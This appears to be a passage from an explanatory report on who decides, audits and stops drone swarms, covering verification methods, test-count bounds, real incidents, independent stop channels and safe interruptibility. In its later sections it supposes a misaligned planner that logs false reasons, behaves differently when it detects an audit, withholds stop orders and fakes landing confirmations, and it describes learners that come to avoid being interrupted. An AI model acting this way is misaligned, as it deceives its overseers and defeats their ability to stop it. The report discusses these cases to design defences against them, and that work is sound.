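Under central control, drones still make some decisions themselves because the planner is too slow or may be out of reach. A drone about to hit a tree cannot wait for a new trajectory. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, an Air Force engineer, compares this with a pilot flying in formation, who needs no order to avoid colliding with the lead aircraft. Enloe wants drones to have the same basic self-reliance, but expects manufacturers to leave it out unless military buyers include it in their requirements. Purchasing officials therefore also have some authority over the design.

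Lost-link behavior, which people set before launch, is another exception to the planner's authority. If twelve of the twenty drones lose contact behind a ridge, those twelve follow the preset behavior and the planner controls only the other eight.

A person who approves a planner's choices may also have less authority than they appear to have. In the backpack search, there are 969 ways to choose three of the other nineteen drones. If the planner shows the commander three of these groups, it has rejected the other 966. The commander can pick the best of the three but may never learn about a better group that the planner ranked low because of an outdated battery report.

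In CODE, a program run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, the aircraft recommended actions, and a human supervisor could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more information, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. The supervisor had this authority during a mission only while the communications link worked. In a test in Arizona in late 2018, the aircraft completed their mission without live human direction when communications failed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

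Even with a working link, the supervisor must be able to judge the planner's recommendations. Verbruggen warns that operators may lose track of the situation or accept a machine's advice uncritically. A commander who has ten seconds and sees only a list of drone numbers will probably approve whatever is at the top. If the same commander had a map, the reasons for each option, and time to ask for alternatives, they could make a real choice. The commander has much more authority in the second case, although the planner is equally central in both.

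### Does anybody decide in an emergent swarm?

Some descriptions of emergent swarms suggest that nobody decides what they do. Roper said of Perdix that "the swarm has no leader", and Verbruggen argues that an operator cannot command a swarm as such, because physically only the individual drones exist. The flocking model by Vicsek and colleagues gives this view some support, because its particles end up with a common heading that no particle or person selected.

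The same thing can happen in the backpack search. Suppose the drone that spots the backpack broadcasts a call, eight drones receive it, and each joins with a probability of 3/8. On average three will join, but exactly three join only about 28 percent of the time. The finder could repeat the call if too few arrive, and extra drones could leave. If drones 2, 11 and 17 end up over the backpack, their positions and a few random numbers led them there, and no person or machine compared the possible groups and chose that one.

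But the designers chose 3/8, the range of the call and the rule that three drones are enough, and they decided to let chance pick the drones. The designers of an emergent swarm decide what it can do, even when nobody selects the particular result, just as the organizer of a lottery decides who may enter and how many prizes there are without choosing the winner.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that robot swarms "ultimately operate at the direction of human decision makers". People do set the goal and decide to launch, but that doesn't mean they foresaw the result. Hälterlein notes that some supporters of autonomous weapons similarly argue that a human remains responsible because the human decides in advance what the weapon may attack and how. Hälterlein objects that programming an emergent swarm in advance cannot remove the risk of unintended attacks, because even a small change to the rules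 can have uncertain effects on the whole group. At the extreme, some theorists imagine a swarm so self-contained that nobody outside it could control it.

That extreme doesn't describe swarms whose designers can rewrite the rules and whose operators can set a boundary. Hälterlein also reports that engineers expect to control swarms indirectly, by changing the rules or their parameters. The objection is stronger on foresight, because a person can set a rule without being able to predict what it will make twenty drones do. Learned policies make prediction harder, because the designer chooses the rewards and training produces the behavior.

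Authority can also be spread so widely that nobody decides an important outcome. Suppose a programmer set each drone's chance of joining after a call at 3/8, assuming that eight drones would receive it. Months later, a mission planner spaces the drones farther apart to cover more ground, and only four are in range. The chance that none of them joins after the first call rises from about 2 percent to 15 percent. Each choice was reasonable, but the programmer didn't know about the new spacing, and the planner may never have heard of the 3/8.

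## Auditing the group before and after a mission

An auditor has two chances to catch the mismatch between the programmer's 3/8 and the planner's wider spacing. Before launch, tests at the new spacing would show that calls too often go unanswered. After a failed search, the drones' logs would show which of them received the call and how each responded.

### Checking a central plan before launch

A central planner is one program with one objective, such as minimizing total distance. An auditor can read the objective, judge whether it matches what the fire service wants, and test the planner on simulated fires. Vásárhelyi finds central control easier to test and certify because a single control logic makes all the decisions.

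The auditor can also check the plan without studying the planner. If the planner produces twenty trajectories, a short, separate program can test whether any of them enters the helicopters' corridor and whether any of the 190 pairs come within ten meters of each other. A plan that passes satisfies those two rules, whether the Hungarian method or a neural network produced it. When the planner revises the plan in flight, the program has to run again before the upload.

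This check covers only the written rules. The planner that keeps its drones over open grassland would pass, because all its trajectories follow those rules. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to notice that the planner maximizes area, or simulate a fire with people in the wooded valley and see whether any drone goes there.

### Short rules and unwritten behavior

Before takeoff, an auditor can check only an emergent swarm's local rules, because the group has no overall plan. The alpha algorithm, a standard example, keeps robots together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts its presence. If it detects fewer neighbors than a set number, alpha, it turns around. When it detects enough again, it turns in a random direction. These rules are easy to understand, but reading them doesn't show whether the swarm will stay together.

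In 2005, Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, proposed a way to answer such questions by proof. The engineer writes one robot's rules in logic, combines the robots into a description of the swarm, writes down the desired group behavior, and then tries to prove that it follows. The method uses temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One property for the alpha algorithm was:

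always, eventually: every robot has at least one neighbor in range

Robots may lose contact under this rule, but there must always be a later moment when every robot has a neighbor. A stricter property requires that, from some moment on, every robot always has at least k neighbors. With k = 4, a swarm of twenty could satisfy it after splitting into four separate groups of five, and Winfield and colleagues point out that the alpha algorithm can cause this kind of split. An engineer could therefore prove the property for a swarm that still breaks apart, because the formula doesn't require the robots to stay in one group.

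The proof also required a much simpler model, in which the robots moved on a grid in four directions, had no collision avoidance and needed only one neighbor. The researchers also had to limit the grid and the number of robots to use an automatic prover, and the proofs still took a long time.

Model checking is a more automatic method. A program works through every state that a model of the swarm can reach, and either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, a series of steps that breaks it. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied this method to the alpha algorithm. They contrast it with testing, which finds errors only in situations that somebody thought to test. When the checker finds a counterexample, engineers work out whether the fault is in the swarm's rules or in the model, correct it and run the check again.

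The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a grid of 25 squares, a robot that can face four ways and be in one of two modes has 200 possible states. Two robots have up to 40,000 combinations, three have up to 8 million, and ten have up to about 100 sextillion (10²³). According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), experiments that modeled each robot's controller closely, including its probabilities, were feasible only for fewer than four robots.

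If the robots are identical, the model can count how many are in each mode instead of tracking each one. Twenty robots with six modes each have about 3.7 quadrillion combinations, but only 53,130 possible sets of counts. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) uses a related method to verify a swarm of any size by checking one small model. But a model that only counts modes leaves out the robots' positions, so it can't show whether a drone enters the helicopters' corridor.

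Even a complete proof applies only to the model. Programmers often write the robots' software by hand from the specification, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* notes, and they can make mistakes that the proof doesn't cover.

### Robots at the fire exit

Many swarm rules involve chance, so it may be impossible to prove that the group will never break a requirement. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely the group is to break it within a given time.

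*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes this method in a wider process for showing that a swarm is safe. According to the paper, existing robot standards cover individual robots but not what a group does together. The process has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, choosing test data, designing the behavior, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developers record their evidence and how it supports their safety claims, and they can go back if they find a problem.

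The researchers' example is a swarm that fetches and stores coats in a public cloakroom. Several requirements apply to the group. For instance, fewer than 10 percent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, and hard collisions must rise by less than 0.1 percent if a tenth of the robots lose communication. The researchers choose a method to check each requirement. A probabilistic model suits the rule about standing still, while a failed wheel motor is easier to test than to model. They have not yet worked through the whole process for any swarm, and the process doesn't cover robots that learn.

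In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) then checked part of the cloakroom design. Five robots looked for three carriers in a room 3.7 meters square and were supposed to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. The researchers used the simulation data to build their models for the probabilistic checker.

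The robots broke the fire-exit rule at every level. In the model based on the simple simulator, the checker found a path into the forbidden zone that took about 11 seconds. The detailed simulation and the real robots differed in how long the violations lasted:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer | 11 s | 44 s |
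| One robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

An auditor using only the simulation would have found the problem but might have underestimated it. However, five real trials are too few to measure the difference well. The robots wandered at random and avoided obstacles, so no faulty line of code sent them to the exit. The researchers suggest placing a radio beacon at the exit and adding a rule that makes the robots avoid it.

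### How many clean runs are enough

Testing can limit how often a group fails, even when nobody can predict its behavior. Suppose each run has a chance p of failing, and the runs are independent. Then:

chance of n clean runs = (1 − p)^n

If the failure rate p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is just under 5 percent, and it is lower if p is higher. A tester who sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n clean runs support an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5 percent when p is close to 3/n. A hundred clean runs support a limit of about 3 percent.

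If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. Twenty drones on one flight count as one run, because they fly in the same weather and affect each other. If engineers change the software, the old runs no longer count in full, since the new version could fail in new ways.

The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. In Horaira's simulations, drones overlapped in five runs, or about 1 in 4,200. A tester who did 3,000 runs with the same mix of conditions would have about an even chance of seeing no overlap. Four of the five runs with overlap used groups of 150 or 300 drones, so a tester who left out those group sizes would have missed these cases, however many runs they did.

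Swarms are easy to simulate, but few researchers test real ones outdoors. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 recent papers on robot swarms. Only 8 percent included outdoor experiments, and only 1 percent used more than three drones. Their own tests included six outdoor flights by a swarm of eight. Six flights without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 39 percent.

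Flight testing alone cannot practically show that a drone swarm meets aviation safety targets. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) sets a limit of one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours. To support that figure, testers would need 30 million hours without one, or about 3,400 years of continuous flight. The proposed design puts a simpler safety monitor on separate hardware, where it enforces fixed limits on the unpredictable swarm software. The researchers calculate that the swarm could meet the target if the monitor catches more than 99.91 percent of dangerous errors. Testers could support that percentage by planting about 3,300 faults, provided the monitor caught every one, but the result would hold only for the kinds of fault they planted.

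Phillips and colleagues also limit what they have to verify. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcasts it to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. A check takes about half a second, mostly for the broadcast. The method doesn't require predicting the swarm's behavior over an hour, but it checks only for collisions and depends on a simplified model of how the drones move and on messages arriving in time.

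### Reconstructing a central mission

If a central planner logs every report it receives, every order it sends, its software version and any random numbers it uses, an investigator can replay the mission and get the same orders.

Suppose the planner sends drone 13 to photograph the red backpack, and the drone's battery runs out on the way. The log shows the planner was using a ten-minute-old report of a 60 percent charge. The investigator replaces that entry with the true charge, 20 percent, and runs the planner again. If the planner now picks drone 15, the old report explains the original choice.

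Replaying the planner's decisions works only if the log contains what the planner received, when it received it. If someone later corrects a battery reading in the record, the replay won't show the error. If the software runs several calculations at once, the log may also have to include the order in which they finished, or the same inputs could produce a different plan. Investigators still need the drones' own logs, because a drone may have dodged a tree or switched to its lost-link behavior.

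### Reconstructing an emergent mission

In an emergent swarm, no single machine has the whole record, so each drone has to log its sensor readings, the messages it receives, its random numbers and its movements. If twenty drones broadcast once a second and each hears ten neighbors, they generate 220 message entries a second. A central planner that receives one report from each drone and sends back one order every second generates 40.

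The logs also need synchronized clocks. Suppose two drones collide after both turned. Drone 4's log records its turn at 10:42:15.2 and drone 7's log records its turn at 10:42:15.4, so drone 7 seems to have reacted to drone 4. But if drone 7's clock was 0.3 seconds fast, drone 7 turned first. Satellite navigation can keep clocks much closer than that, but jamming, or software that timestamps events late, can make the logged times wrong.

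Even the small cloakroom experiment had gaps in its tracking data. Abeywickrama and colleagues tracked their five robots with an array of cameras, which recorded different robots at slightly different moments, so they had to reduce about 100 readings a second to the one nearest each full second. Robots also disappeared from view under the carriers. Position data covered only 79 to 90 percent of the time, and one robot went unrecorded for 22.8 seconds.

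Some drones may be lost along with their logs. Their neighbors' logs still contain the messages they sent, so an investigator can often tell where a lost drone was shortly before it crashed. But its camera images and the random numbers it used may be gone, in which case the investigator may not be able to tell why it made its last turn.

With enough logs, an investigator can replay each drone separately to check whether it followed its rules. For the unanswered call about the backpack, the replay would show that four drones received the call, none malfunctioned, and each stayed on its old course by chance. The cause lies in two settings that people chose when they designed the swarm. No single log entry would show this, so the investigator would have to simulate the search many times at both spacings and compare how often calls go unanswered.

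### Golden Horde: a known fault and conflicting accounts

In the December 2020 Golden Horde test, the Air Force Research Laboratory could reconstruct how two bombs made a joint decision. Space War's *Air Force tests collaborative small diameter bombs* gives the sequence, from the bombs' first contact with each other to their choice of two targets instead of a GPS jammer. The decision was relatively easy to trace because there were only two bombs and the rules were written down. The laboratory also traced the failed strike to the wrong software being loaded, which kept the new targets from reaching the navigation system. A ground test that followed one new target to the navigation system would probably have exposed the fault.

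Outsiders had more trouble establishing what the bombs did, and published accounts conflict on two points. Inside Defense reported that the bombs had identified GPS jammers as the higher-priority targets, but according to the Air Force, they passed over a jammer for something else. Verbruggen wrote in 2021 that the bombs hit the wrong target. In the official account, quoted in Defense.info's *Air Force Research Lab’s Golden Horde Swarming Weapons*, they hit a fail-safe location, where they were supposed to go if they had no updated targets. The bombs' records could settle both points.

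Tracing the failure to a bad software load also does not explain how that load passed the checks before takeoff. Colonel Garry Haase, who commanded the laboratory's munitions directorate, told Inside Defense that the laboratory was fixing its software processes.

### Orlando: a central plan that never arrived

On December 21, 2024, drones collided at the start of a 500-drone Christmas-season show in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a child. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes several errors. About five drones had not accepted their launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet. The systems then showed green on all but two drones, which the crew removed, but nobody had sent the launch file with the final flight paths.

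The show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 meters from the center by about 12 meters. The rotation brought the geofence, the software boundary that the drones must not cross, too close to the audience. The operator had also set the fence to 5 meters instead of the usual 1 meter, which reduced the safety area further.

A central plan helped here because investigators could compare it with what the drones did. But the evidence was scattered because each drone recorded its flight on its own memory card. The operator recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their cards to the NTSB, police recovered one drone, and five probably sank in the lake.

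The preliminary findings don't explain why the launch went ahead despite the missing file, or what path the drone took before it hit the child. The operator, whose conduct was under investigation, found the rotation by reviewing the logs. The NTSB could use the memory cards to check that finding independently.

### The Army network without a user log

A central system doesn't automatically produce a record that auditors can use. One example is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects commanders, soldiers, vehicles and sensors, and whose applications include drone operations.

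On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that "we cannot see what users are doing". According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorized user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance, and the system didn't log their actions. Chiulli also warned that an enemy could gain lasting access without the Army detecting it.

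The Army could find flaws in the software, but without a user log it could not tell who had opened or misused classified data. One outside application had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

Anduril, which led work on the prototype, told Reuters that the memo was out of date, and Palantir, a partner, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army had since reduced several of the risks. Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to how Chiulli had raised them, arguing in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) that people should discuss such concerns instead of writing memos. Discussion may solve problems faster, but without memos, later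 auditors would have no dated record of who knew about them.

By August 2026, the Army was scanning every application before and during use, officials said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and isolated it while investigators looked for signs of an attack. These measures make the software easier to check, but the Army would also need a reliable record of each user's actions to establish who gave a drone an order. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army planned to review the system's vulnerabilities further in later tests.

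### When the planner's log misleads

Vásárhelyi's argument that central control is easier to certify holds well for drone shows, because engineers can read the software that assigns the drones. If the planner is a trained neural network or a language model, the auditor still has one program and one log to inspect, but may be unable to tell from them why the planner made its decisions.

A replay can show that the planner gives the same order again, but not why. The software could prompt a language model to explain each order, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the process that led to the order. It could be wrong by accident, or a misaligned planner could use it to hide what it is doing.

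Suppose the planner that is biased toward grassland logs "wind too strong" whenever it avoids the wooded valley. Its log has no gaps, and each order comes with a sensible reason. An auditor could compare the entries with readings from an independent weather station, or replay the mission with light winds. If the planner still avoids the valley in the replay, something other than wind is at least part of the reason.

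A deceptive planner might recognize the replay, perhaps from its old dates or unusually smooth weather, and search the valley only during audits. The testing bound would then fail too, because three thousand clean runs support a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if the planner behaves in tests as it does on missions. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

The auditor also needs a log that the planner cannot rewrite. One method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If the system sends the latest code to an outside party every minute, nobody can change an older entry without creating a mismatch. This method doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written. Shared ledgers also have limits. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) mentions an earlier design that used one but still depended on a single monitoring point.

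Separate recorders on the drones are a stronger check. If the planner's log shows that drone 9 searched the valley, investigators can compare that entry with drone 9's memory card. The log could still give false reasons for the planner's decisions, but a false record of where it sent the drones would be hard to hide. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) proposes an outside monitor for surveillance swarms that use a language model. The monitor judges whether the group is meeting its mission requirements and keeps evidence for each verdict, even when messages are missing or hostile. So far, the researchers have evaluated it only in simulation.

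Handwritten local rules avoid part of this problem because they contain no hidden reasons, even if their effects are hard to predict. In a swarm with trained policies, every drone may carry the same unreadable network, and the auditor also has to collect twenty logs. A central planner that engineers can read is therefore the easiest of these designs to audit. If engineers can't read the planner, auditors can still check every order against written rules, but they would catch the neglected valley only if someone had required the drones to search it.

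## Stopping or redirecting a group in flight

Auditors work before takeoff and after landing, but someone must also be able to stop the group in flight. Suppose a water bomber is three minutes from the fire and the commander wants every drone out of its way. The drones have to receive the order, accept it as genuine, and then stop without hitting each other.

### A stop order through the central controller

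Under central control, the commander presses a button, the ground software passes the order to the planner, and the planner sends it to the drones. If the planner addresses 100 drones one at a time and each message takes 5 milliseconds, the last drone receives the order after half a second. A single broadcast reaches them all in 5 milliseconds.

If half of all messages are lost, the planner has to repeat the broadcast. At ten broadcasts a second, each drone has a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing every one in the first second, so there is about a 91 percent chance that all 100 drones have received the order by then. After a second and a half, the chance is 99.7 percent. These figures assume that messages are lost independently. A drone behind a hill may miss every broadcast, so the planner should also ask for confirmations and show the commander which drones have not replied.

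Sending a stop order through the planner is fast, but only if the planner passes it on. The planner may have crashed, or it may be running a three-second calculation and not read new input until it finishes. In an orchestrator, the language model might interpret "stop" as an order to stop taking pictures. A misaligned planner that maximizes the area covered might withhold the order because grounded drones cover nothing. It could also fake the landing confirmations, so that the commander's display would show 100 drones as landed while they were still in the air.

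### A stop channel that bypasses the planner

Engineers can avoid this dependence with an independent stop channel. The commander has a separate transmitter with its own battery and frequency. Each drone carries a second receiver, connected to a small processor that sits between the mission computer and the flight controller. When a valid stop order arrives, this processor cuts off the mission computer's commands and starts a preset action, such as landing. Rocket ranges use a similar arrangement that lets a safety officer end a flight without going through the rocket's guidance computer.

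The channel is independent only if the planner cannot interfere with it. A stop button on the planner's own screen is not independent, because the planner's software handles the click. Neither is a separate transmitter if the planner can update the stop processor's software. Engineers should test the channel with the planner switched off, and again with the planner sending "continue" as fast as it can. Confirmations should come back over the independent channel, or the commander will have to rely on the planner's report of whether the command worked.

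The extra hardware adds weight and cost, and a fault in it can bring down a healthy drone. Designers also have to choose what "stop" means. Cutting the motors ends a flight most reliably, but a quadcopter then falls on whatever is below it. Hovering avoids the fall but leaves the drones in the water bomber's path. An armed drone may need to abandon its attack and keep flying.

### Passing the order from neighbor to neighbor

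An emergent swarm has no central planner that could block an order to stop or redirect. If the commander's transmitter can reach every drone, broadcasting the order works as it does under central control. If it reaches only some of them, those drones have to relay the order to the rest.

Suppose 100 drones fly in a 10 by 10 grid and each can reach only its four nearest neighbors. The commander's order reaches a drone in one corner, and each drone that receives it repeats it to its neighbors. The opposite corner is nine steps across and nine steps up, so the order needs 18 hops to get there. At 0.1 seconds per hop, the last drone receives it after 1.8 seconds. If the order starts at one of the four central drones, it needs at most 10 hops, and if it starts at all four corners at once, it needs at most 8.

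With half of the messages lost, each hop takes two tries on average, so the order takes an average of 3.6 seconds to travel any one path of 18 hops. But the grid has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners, and the order arrives by whichever is fastest. A second informed neighbor also raises a drone's chance of receiving the order in each round from 1 in 2 to 3 in 4, which cuts its average wait from 0.2 seconds to about 0.13. The order therefore usually reaches the far corner in less than 3.6 seconds, though never in less than 1.8.

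A drone that lands as soon as it receives the order to land may break the relay chain, because its radio has a shorter range on the ground. It should repeat the order for several seconds before landing. It also needs to keep following its separation rule while it stops, or a gust could push it into a neighbor.

In a dense flock, it is dangerous for a stop order to reach drones at different times. At 8 meters per second, a drone that receives the order half a second after the drone ahead of it flies 4 meters farther before it begins to brake. In Vásárhelyi's outdoor flock, that could have used up most of the gap between the closest drones. Designers can reduce this risk by putting a time in the order, such as "stop at 10:42:20", so that every drone that has received it brakes at the same moment, but the whole group then flies on for a few more seconds.

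Repeating an order does not help if part of the swarm is out of range. If 30 of the 100 drones have drifted behind a ridge, the order reaches only the other 70. Those drones can store it and pass it on if they meet the 30 later, but that may be after the water bomber arrives. The 30 drones also have no obvious sign that anything is wrong, because each still receives messages from its neighbors. Under central control, a drone behind the ridge would at least detect that it had lost contact with its controller.

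### What a drone does when it loses contact

A drone that detects the silence switches to its lost-link behavior. The four common choices suit different situations:

| Behavior | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Clears the airspace soonest | The drone may come down in the fire, on a road or among people |
| Return | The crew gets the drone back | Many drones may converge on one place, and each needs working navigation |
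| Loiter | The link may recover, and the mission can resume | The drone stays in the way and uses up its battery |
| Carry on | The drone may finish its task | Nobody can stop or redirect it |

Designers can combine these responses. A drone might loiter for a minute in case the link recovers, then return, and land early if its battery runs low. If twelve drones return together, each needs its own altitude. Spaced 5 meters apart vertically, they form a stack 55 meters high, and the crew of the water bomber has to know where that stack is.

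Designers must also set how long a drone waits before it treats the link as lost. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and half are lost at random. A drone that gives up after five misses in a row will abandon a working link about once a minute. With a limit of ten misses, this happens about once every 34 minutes, and with twenty, about once every 24 days. But twenty misses take twenty seconds, and in that time a drone flying at 10 meters per second covers 200 meters without supervision.

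A lost-link timer doesn't protect the commander from a misaligned planner, which can keep sending heartbeats while ignoring the stop order. The timer can also fail in an emergent swarm if the drones in a cut-off fragment accept messages from each other as proof of contact.

### Permission that expires

The remedy for both problems is to let each drone fly only while it holds a current permission from the commander, rather than until someone stops it. The commander's own device, separate from the planner, issues a new permission every few seconds, and each one expires after a fixed time. To stop the group, the commander stops issuing permissions. A misaligned planner can block them, but that only makes the drones stop sooner.

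Drones in an emergent swarm can pass the permission from neighbor to neighbor. Each copy has to carry the time the commander issued it, so that old copies circulating in a fragment expire on schedule, as the fading claims in Horaira's simulation do. The 30 drones behind the ridge then stop without receiving any order, provided their clocks are reliable. An attacker could extend a drone's permission by imitating satellite signals to set its clock back, so the drone should also count elapsed time on board.

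Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and the device sends a new one every 20. A drone has three chances to receive a replacement before its current one expires. If half of the messages are lost, it misses all three 1 time in 8. If the device instead sends one every 5 seconds, the drone has twelve chances and misses them all 1 time in 4,096.

The drawback is that the group also stops when it loses the signal. If permissions last 60 seconds, an enemy who jams them for that long stops every drone without shooting at any. If they last ten minutes, the enemy has to jam for up to ten minutes, but a group that ought to stop may keep going for just as long and fly up to 6 kilometers at 10 meters per second. No permission length avoids this tradeoff, because a drone can't distinguish jamming from a commander's decision to stop renewing.

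Separate permissions to fly and to attack make the choice between stopping drones that lose contact and letting them carry on less stark. An armed drone's permission to fly might last half an hour, while its permission to attack lasts 30 seconds unless renewed. If jamming blocked renewal, the drones would come home without firing. A commander who expects constant jamming may find even that unacceptable, which is the main argument for letting drones carry on when jammed. A fire service has less reason to accept the danger of drones carrying on without contact, since few people would want to jam its drones.

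Designers must decide whether the commander renews the permission by hand or the device renews it automatically. If the commander has to press a button every minute, a two-hour mission requires 120 presses, and the commander may soon press it without looking at the display. If the device renews the permission automatically, the drones will keep flying even if the commander has collapsed or walked away.

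### Forged stop orders

If the drones accept stop orders from anyone, an attacker could ground all 100 with a single forged message lasting 5 milliseconds, which the drones would relay to their neighbors. Jamming, by contrast, has to last until the drones' permission runs out. A forged order to change course could be worse than a forged stop order.

The drones therefore have to check who sent an order. One method puts the same secret key on the commander's device and on every drone. The device uses the key to calculate a short code from the order and sends the code with it. Each drone repeats the calculation and checks that the two codes match. This method is fast, but an attacker who recovers one crashed drone can extract the key and forge orders to all the others.

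A digital signature avoids this weakness by using two related keys. The commander's private key creates the signature, and the public key on each drone can only check it, so an attacker who captures a drone does not gain a key for signing orders. Because drones relaying a signed order cannot change it, a hostile drone in the chain could withhold a stop order but not forge one.

An attacker could still record a genuine stop order and send it again the next day. Each order therefore needs a mission number and a counter, and drones reject any order whose counter is no higher than that of the last order they accepted.

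Strict checks can also block a legitimate stop. If the only private key is on a device that has been destroyed, nobody can stop the drones until their permissions expire. To avoid this, several people could each hold a key that can stop the group, while restarting it requires the commander's key. Factories often set up emergency stop buttons this way, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed one. An army under attack may weigh those harms differently, since each extra key is another one the enemy could steal and use to stop the drones.

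### When intervening early makes things worse

A genuine order that arrives promptly can still do harm if the group is in the middle of a maneuver. Suppose a flock of twenty drones has split evenly around the east and west sides of a hill and would rejoin on its own in 20 seconds. If the operator orders it to head west, the western half flies away from the hill while the eastern half flies toward it, and the two halves may lose contact and never rejoin. If the operator waited half a minute, the flock would already be back together and would turn as one group.

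Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, studied operators guiding a simulated swarm through a foraging task. They call it neglect benevolence when an operator does better by letting the swarm stabilize before giving it a new command. Successful operators used this in different ways. Communication delay made control harder because operators were reacting to the swarm's past state, but a display that predicted its current state helped.

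Waiting to send a new target can even get the group there sooner. Suppose a group covers half of the remaining distance to its target every ten seconds. It has just set off for a point 100 meters away when the operator decides it should hold at 60 meters instead. If the operator sends the new target immediately, the group slows down as it approaches and takes 59 seconds to come within a meter of it. If the operator waits 13 seconds, the group is passing the 60-meter point and can stop there almost at once. Waiting until the group has settled at 100 meters would be slower than either. The best moment to send the target depends on how the swarm moves, which an operator can rarely calculate during a mission.

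A commander redirecting a swarm may need to wait for it to regroup, but this doesn't justify delaying an emergency stop. If a water bomber is on its way, the commander cannot wait for the flock to rejoin. Designers should define the emergency order as an action that is safe in any formation, such as braking with the separation rule still active and then descending. They should also keep the software from postponing a stop because the group "has not settled", since that would give the software authority over the stop.

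### Drones that learn from interruptions

Some drones learn by trial and error, and they can learn to avoid situations in which people stop them. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for searching a wooded valley and 6 for searching grassland. Smoke often fills the valley, so the operators recall the drone from half of its flights there. Recalled flights earn nothing, so valley flights average 5 points. A drone that learns from these averages will stay over the grassland, although the operators never wanted it to avoid the valley.

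Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out when a learner avoids this bias. In their definition, a safely interruptible agent eventually learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, move the estimated value of an action toward these targets:

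Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and Q is the estimated value of an action. The number γ (gamma) discounts later rewards and is close to 1 here. In the valley, the drone can search, worth 10, or return, worth 0. Sarsa uses the value of the action the drone takes next, including a forced return, so its estimate for entering the valley averages 5. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so its estimate stays at 10 however often the operators recall the drone.

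Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. The changed version updates its estimates using the action the agent would have chosen, not the forced one. Their proof for these methods requires a finite number of situations and actions, and the interruption must work by replacing the agent's action. If the drone instead perceived a recall as part of the valley, like bad weather, Q-learning would lower its estimate of the valley too.

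The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation. If the operators recalled every flight into the valley, the drone would never learn how useful it is to search there. In the proof, the agent therefore sometimes ignores interruptions early on, and the chance that it obeys rises toward certainty slowly enough for it to keep exploring. This learning has to take place in a simulator before real flights, because a stop button that sometimes fails is unacceptable above a crowd.

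Groups add another difficulty, because a drone can learn from interruptions to its partners. Suppose two drones earn 10 points each when they photograph a hot spot from both sides, and a drone that photographs it alone earns 2. If the operators recall drone 2 half of the time, drone 1 averages 6 points at the hot spot. It may learn to avoid places where its partner is often recalled, although nobody has interrupted drone 1.

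In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues replaced the earlier definition with one that suits multiple learning agents. Interruptions must not prevent the agents from exploring, and the way an agent updates its estimates must not depend on how often interruptions occur. They proved that agents can meet this standard if each observes every agent's actions and uses a suitable update rule. Drone 1 would then record the 2 points under "I search, drone 2 returns" and keep its estimate of 10 for searching together. However, the number of joint actions grows very quickly with the number of drones, and twenty drones with five actions each have about 95 trillion.

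The same conditions are not enough for agents that observe only their own actions, as drones in an emergent swarm often do. The researchers' solution is to signal every interruption and exclude the affected observations from learning. For example, drone 1 would discard its observations from flights on which the operators recalled drone 2. But the signal has to reach drone 1, which may be difficult when links are failing.

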